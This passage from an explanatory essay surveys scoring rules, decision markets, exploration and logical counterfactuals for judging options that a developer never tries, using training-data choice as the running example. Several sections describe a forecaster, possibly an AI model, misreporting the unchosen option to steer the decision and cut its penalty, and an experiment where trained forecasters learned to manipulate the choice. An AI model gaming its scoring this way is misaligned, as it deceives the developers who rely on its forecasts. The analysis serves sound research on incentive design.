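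People have no trouble taking the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a full account of what a decision-maker is doing when it considers an option it won't take. They aren't predicting that future machines will make this exact mistake. A developer comparing A with B has an easier problem, because the developer is outside the training program and can treat the dataset as an input to it. The difficulty becomes more relevant when a model helps choose its own training data, because its beliefs about B then help determine whether anyone ever tries B.

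### Interventions, traders and random exploration

No program can be sure that its hardware will work, so every option has some chance of being taken and every conditional probability is defined. These probabilities can still be useless. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a bad option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged, so it would pay a lot to have itself reset. The conditional probability reflects the causes of the choice as well as its effects.

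In training, the same confusion arises when developers choose B mainly for certain kinds of checkpoint, and the intervention do(data = B) removes it. It is much less clear how to intervene when a program reasons about its own code, because the intervention has to change a fact of logic that other logical facts depend on. In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, Bunthut (2020) tries to copy the causal method using a graph whose nodes are propositions, but concedes that the attempt is "not workable as is".

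Another proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements by running a simulated market. Small programs called traders bet on statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet badly lose influence. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes a version in which each trader also receives a possible action and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. The agent then compares actions using the set of prices for each one. However, only bets about the action the agent takes affect a trader's influence. If the agent keeps choosing action A, a trader can predict absurdly bad results for action B without losing influence, and Benson-Tilsen expects that the scheme probably still has spurious counterfactuals.

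The remaining proposal is for the agent to try every option occasionally. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent picks at random with some small probability, so it eventually sees what each option does. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of its next one.

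Even random choice can mislead. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished as a freak event, but a policy of stealing would keep the agent from being hired. The agent would therefore wrongly learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. A developer could similarly misjudge B if B's suppliers would start padding it with easy examples once they knew it was the regular choice. This seems a small worry for most decisions about datasets, and random choice is still the only one of the three proposals that produces evidence about B.

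### When only the chosen option is scored

Scoring can give the forecaster a reason to make a wrong forecast about B. Suppose the developer asks for a refusal forecast for each dataset, trains on the dataset with the higher forecast, and then penalizes the forecaster by the squared error on that run. The forecaster knows that the true chances of refusal are 10% for A and 70% for B, and announcing them doesn't change either one.

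If the forecaster is honest, the developer trains on B and the expected charge is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead reports 10% for A and 5% for B, the developer trains on A and the expected charge is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09. The lie more than halves the charge and leaves the developer with a refusal rate 60 percentage points lower. It is never detected, because only the forecast for A is checked, and that forecast is honest.

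According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem extends beyond squared error. If a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster guarantees honesty. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards accuracy without favouring refusal over compliance. In one of their examples, two options have a 50% and a 25% chance of a good result, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecaster scores −0.69 on average. A forecaster that claims the better option has only a 20% chance leads the decision-maker to choose the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and scores −0.56 on average.

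Betting markets have the same weakness. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Each option has its own market, where people bet on what would happen if that option were chosen. The decision-maker takes the option with the best price and cancels all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices imply a two-thirds chance of a profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third.

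Each expert earns points for how much their forecast improves on the previous one. If this expert corrects only the solar figure, the company picks wind and cancels the solar bets, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point for the solar correction. The expert can therefore earn points for knowing that solar is a poor investment only by getting the company to invest in it.

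Bets can also mislead a developer when nobody lies. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight explains that these markets estimate the chance of a result given that the decision-maker picks an option, which can differ from the chance if the option is imposed by intervention. Hanson discusses the same gap in *Decision Selection Bias*. One of Dynomight's examples uses two coins, but it works equally well with two datasets, A and B. Everyone knows that training on A produces a refusal 60% of the time. Training on B produces one either always or never, and one bettor puts the chance of "always" at 59%. That bettor should still pay more for a bet on B than for one on A, because if others discover that B never produces a refusal, its price will fall, the developer will choose A, and the bettor will get the money back.

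A commenter objected that this inflates a price only while cancellation is likely. Once B is about to win, bets on it will stand, so anyone who has overpaid has a reason to sell. On that view, the market may misprice the losing options but still pick the right one. Neither side proved whether the market would pick the right option. Dynomight did prove that no payout rule can fix the prices in general, because two people who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases will always expect the same return from the same bet.

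### Giving every option a chance

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) uses similar reasoning to show that a scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every expert only if each option has some chance of being carried out, whatever the forecasts are. If two experts disagree only about option B, and the developer will certainly not choose B, their disagreement never affects a payment. Any given report then earns both experts the same expected score, so the rule can't make honesty uniquely best for both.

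That condition is also sufficient, as long as the score takes account of the chance. If the developer chooses option a with probability d(a), the charge for a forecast about a becomes

squared error / d(a)

The forecaster is rarely penalized for a forecast about an unlikely option, but the penalty is proportionally larger when it applies. These two effects cancel, so the expected total penalty is the sum of the expected squared errors for all the options, as if the developer had tried every one. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by steering the developer toward A.

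Suppose the developer trains on the dataset with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and on the other with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster's expected charge is

0.9 · (0.21/0.9) + 0.1 · (0.09/0.1) = 0.30

Reporting 5% for B makes A the likely choice. The expected squared error on B is now 0.65² + 0.21 = 0.6325, and the total is

0.9 · (0.09/0.9) + 0.1 · (0.6325/0.1) = 0.7225

Lying worsens the score by 0.4225, the square of the 65-point gap between the report and the truth. The division matters as much as the random choice. Without the division, lying would still score better than honesty, as the middle row of the table shows.

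| How the developer chooses and scores | Expected charge for honesty | Expected charge for reporting 5% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Higher forecast nine times in ten, plain squared error | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Higher forecast nine times in ten, error divided by the chance | 0.30 | 0.7225 |

The guarantee covers each forecast on its own, so an expert who bets repeatedly in a market may still gain by misleading other bettors first and correcting them later. The charges also vary widely. There is a 1% chance that the developer trains on A and gets a refusal, in which case an honest forecaster is charged 0.81/0.1 = 8.1, or 27 times the average. If the less favoured option had one chance in a thousand, a single charge could reach 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows without limit as any option's chance approaches zero. A developer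 who pays experts from a fixed budget therefore has to keep each chance above some minimum. If the largest possible payment before dividing by the option's chance is 1 and the budget is 20, no option can have a chance below 5%.

The developer also has to accept the result of the draw. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of a refusal drops from 70% to 64%. If the developer would discard a model trained on A and then train on B after all, one run in ten is wasted. For a run as expensive as the one Ettinger and colleagues described, that wastes an average of $275,000 per decision. Good forecasts might be worth that much, but it is hard to believe that a developer would follow through. Once the forecasts are in and the draw picks the worse option, the developer has every reason to ignore it, and a forecaster who expects this is in the same position as in the first row of the table.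 Chen and colleagues call a similar promise by a hiring manager "simply not credible behavior".

Some training runs are too dangerous to carry out even with a small probability. A developer can't responsibly promise a one-in-a-hundred chance of training a model on detailed instructions for attacking computer networks just to keep a forecaster honest. But a forecaster who is sure the run will never happen can say anything about it, including that it would be harmless, because the forecast will never be tested. Random choice therefore works best for cheap and safe decisions, such as the late fine-tuning choices described earlier. For those, the developer can often avoid the problem by running both options and scoring both forecasts.

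Hanson's reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, also recommends prices conditional on random decisions. A random draw carries no information about the developer's reasons, so conditioning on it gives the same answer as intervening. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the draw by having experts forecast an observable proxy for each option's result. Their scores depend on the proxy, so the decision-maker remains free to take the best option. In training, the proxy could be a small model trained on each dataset. The forecaster would then have an incentive to predict the small models accurately, but the developer would still have to judge how closely they resemble the large one.

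### Paying for the result

A developer who wants only a good choice can give up on having an accurate forecast for every option. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer let an expert recommend one option, which the developer then always carries out. The expert receives something like shares in the result. One such rule for the running example is

payment = m · y − m²/2

where m is the refusal chance that the expert reports for the recommended dataset, and y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. In effect the expert buys m shares that each pay 1 after a refusal, at a price that rises from 0 to m as the purchase grows. It is worth buying until the price reaches the true chance, so the best report is the honest one.

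An expert who recommends B and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 · 0.7 − 0.49/2 = 0.245. Recommending A and reporting 10% has an expected score of only 0.005. The lie that improved the expert's expected score under squared error now lowers it, and the developer doesn't have to choose at random. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's result, because the rule isn't symmetric and favours refusal.

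Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind can make the expert reveal the best option and its expected value, but nothing else about what that option would do and nothing about the rejected ones. Suppose refusing is worth 1, a partial answer 0.5 and complying 0. A dataset that leads to refusal 70% of the time and compliance otherwise has an average value of 0.7, and so does one that leads to refusal 40% of the time and a partial answer otherwise. If the developer gave extra reward for telling these apart, the expert would start recommending datasets with predictable results over good ones.

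If the developer consults several experts, none of them can be allowed to hold a bet that pays off when the run goes badly. The developer also can't pay experts the way a prediction market does, by how much each report changed the developer's beliefs, so an expert with nothing useful to add may earn as much as one who changed the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each expert's stake in advance, based on how useful their information is likely to be.

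*Joint Scoring Rules* objects that the developer has to put a value on results, which is often hard. A result could also change the developer's values or ability to report them honestly. A single refusal is easy to value. The bigger concern with an AI forecaster is that shares give it a stake in how the run turns out, which LawZero's consequence-invariance is meant to rule out. That stake is harmless if the forecaster can only make a recommendation, but less so if it could also influence the training or the test that decides whether the model refused.

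### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* keeps the accuracy score but uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy on the chosen option minus the average accuracy of the others. With two forecasters and squared error, the first receives

(second forecaster's squared error) − (first forecaster's squared error)

and the second receives the opposite, so the two scores always add up to zero. A predictable option no longer helps either of them, because it helps both equally.

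The developer also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. Under the optimistic rule, the developer takes the highest refusal forecast for each dataset and picks the dataset where it is greatest. Suppose both forecasters report 10% for A and 5% for B. The developer picks A and both score zero. But if one forecaster instead reported the true 70% for B, the developer would choose B, and that forecaster would expect to gain 0.65² = 0.4225 from the other. Each forecaster also has a reason to correct an exaggerated forecast. If both claim 90% for A, either can change its own forecast to the correct 10% and gain 0.8² = 0.64, because the other's 90% forecast still leads the developer to pick A.

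The paper proves that when the forecasters know the true chances, no equilibrium includes such a lie. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. The developer always picks the best option in equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. The paper also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum. The forecasters have no reason to lie about the rejected option, but they have only a weak reason to be exact. A developer who wants accurate forecasts for other options can choose at random among the acceptable ones. This method lets the developer give a dangerous run no chance of being chosen, which Chen and colleagues' method doesn't permit.

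Everything so far assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose instead that the first forecaster knows A leads to refusal 10% of the time, while the second wrongly believes the figure is 40%. Both believe the figure for B is 70%. The developer averages their forecasts, a rule for which the paper proves a similar theorem. If both report honestly, the developer picks B, and both score zero because they agree about it. If the first instead reports 31% for A and 0% for B, the averages are 35.5% for A and 35% for B, so the developer picks A. The first forecaster then expects to gain 0.3² − 0.21² ≈ 0.046, because its forecast for A is still closer to the truth than its rival's.

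The optimistic rule blocks this lie because the developer would still use the honest 70% forecast for B. But the rule handles large mistakes poorly. If the second forecaster mistakenly gave A a 75% chance, the developer would train on A even though the first had honestly reported 10%. The paper leaves a theory for forecasters with different information to future work, but notes that the problem may be smaller when both forecasters come from one model.

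Its experiment tests that case. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight facts about the situation. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that the forecasts favoured. Training let the forecasting models learn to influence this choice. Those scored on accuracy alone became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

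With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving. This held whether a model competed against an identical copy of itself or against a second forecast from the same model with some of its units randomly switched off. The second method also corrected models that had already learned to manipulate the choice, and it did so faster and further than training in which forecasts had no influence.

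The results support the theory in the setting the theory describes. Randomly switching off units makes two forecasts differ, but it doesn't systematically give either forecaster knowledge that the other lacks, as separate records of past runs would for two companies. The lie in the averaging example depends on that kind of knowledge, so the experiment does little to rule it out.

### Judging the chooser

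An outsider might want to judge from a record of past choices whether the developer chooses well. Suppose that before each run a critic names the dataset they would have used. The record shows how each of the developer's choices turned out, but it shows this for the critic's choices only when the two agreed. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether such a record can reveal which of them is better informed, when one knows everything the other does plus something useful.

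If the developer and the critic each name the option they believe is best, the record can't show which of them is better informed. Babichenko then supposes that each wants above all to win the comparison, and considers tests that score every round and compare the averages. When the two choose at the same time, at least one such test identifies the better-informed one in the long run. It works because it changes what they choose, and therefore what the record contains.

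With two options per round, no such test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the value that the best choices would have produced. Choosing by coin toss already achieves half. This bound assumes that the developer cares only about passing the test. Real developers also care about the model they end up with, so the actual loss could be much smaller. Still, as with random choice, learning about the unchosen option means sometimes choosing badly.

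The order of the choices also matters. No test of this kind works in general if one party sees the other's choice before stating its own. An exception is when one option is safe and has a known value, as when a developer decides whether to make a risky change or leave the recipe alone. A test can then work if the critic goes first, but not if the developer does. A critic who wants a fair comparison should therefore put their recommendation on record before the developer announces a decision.
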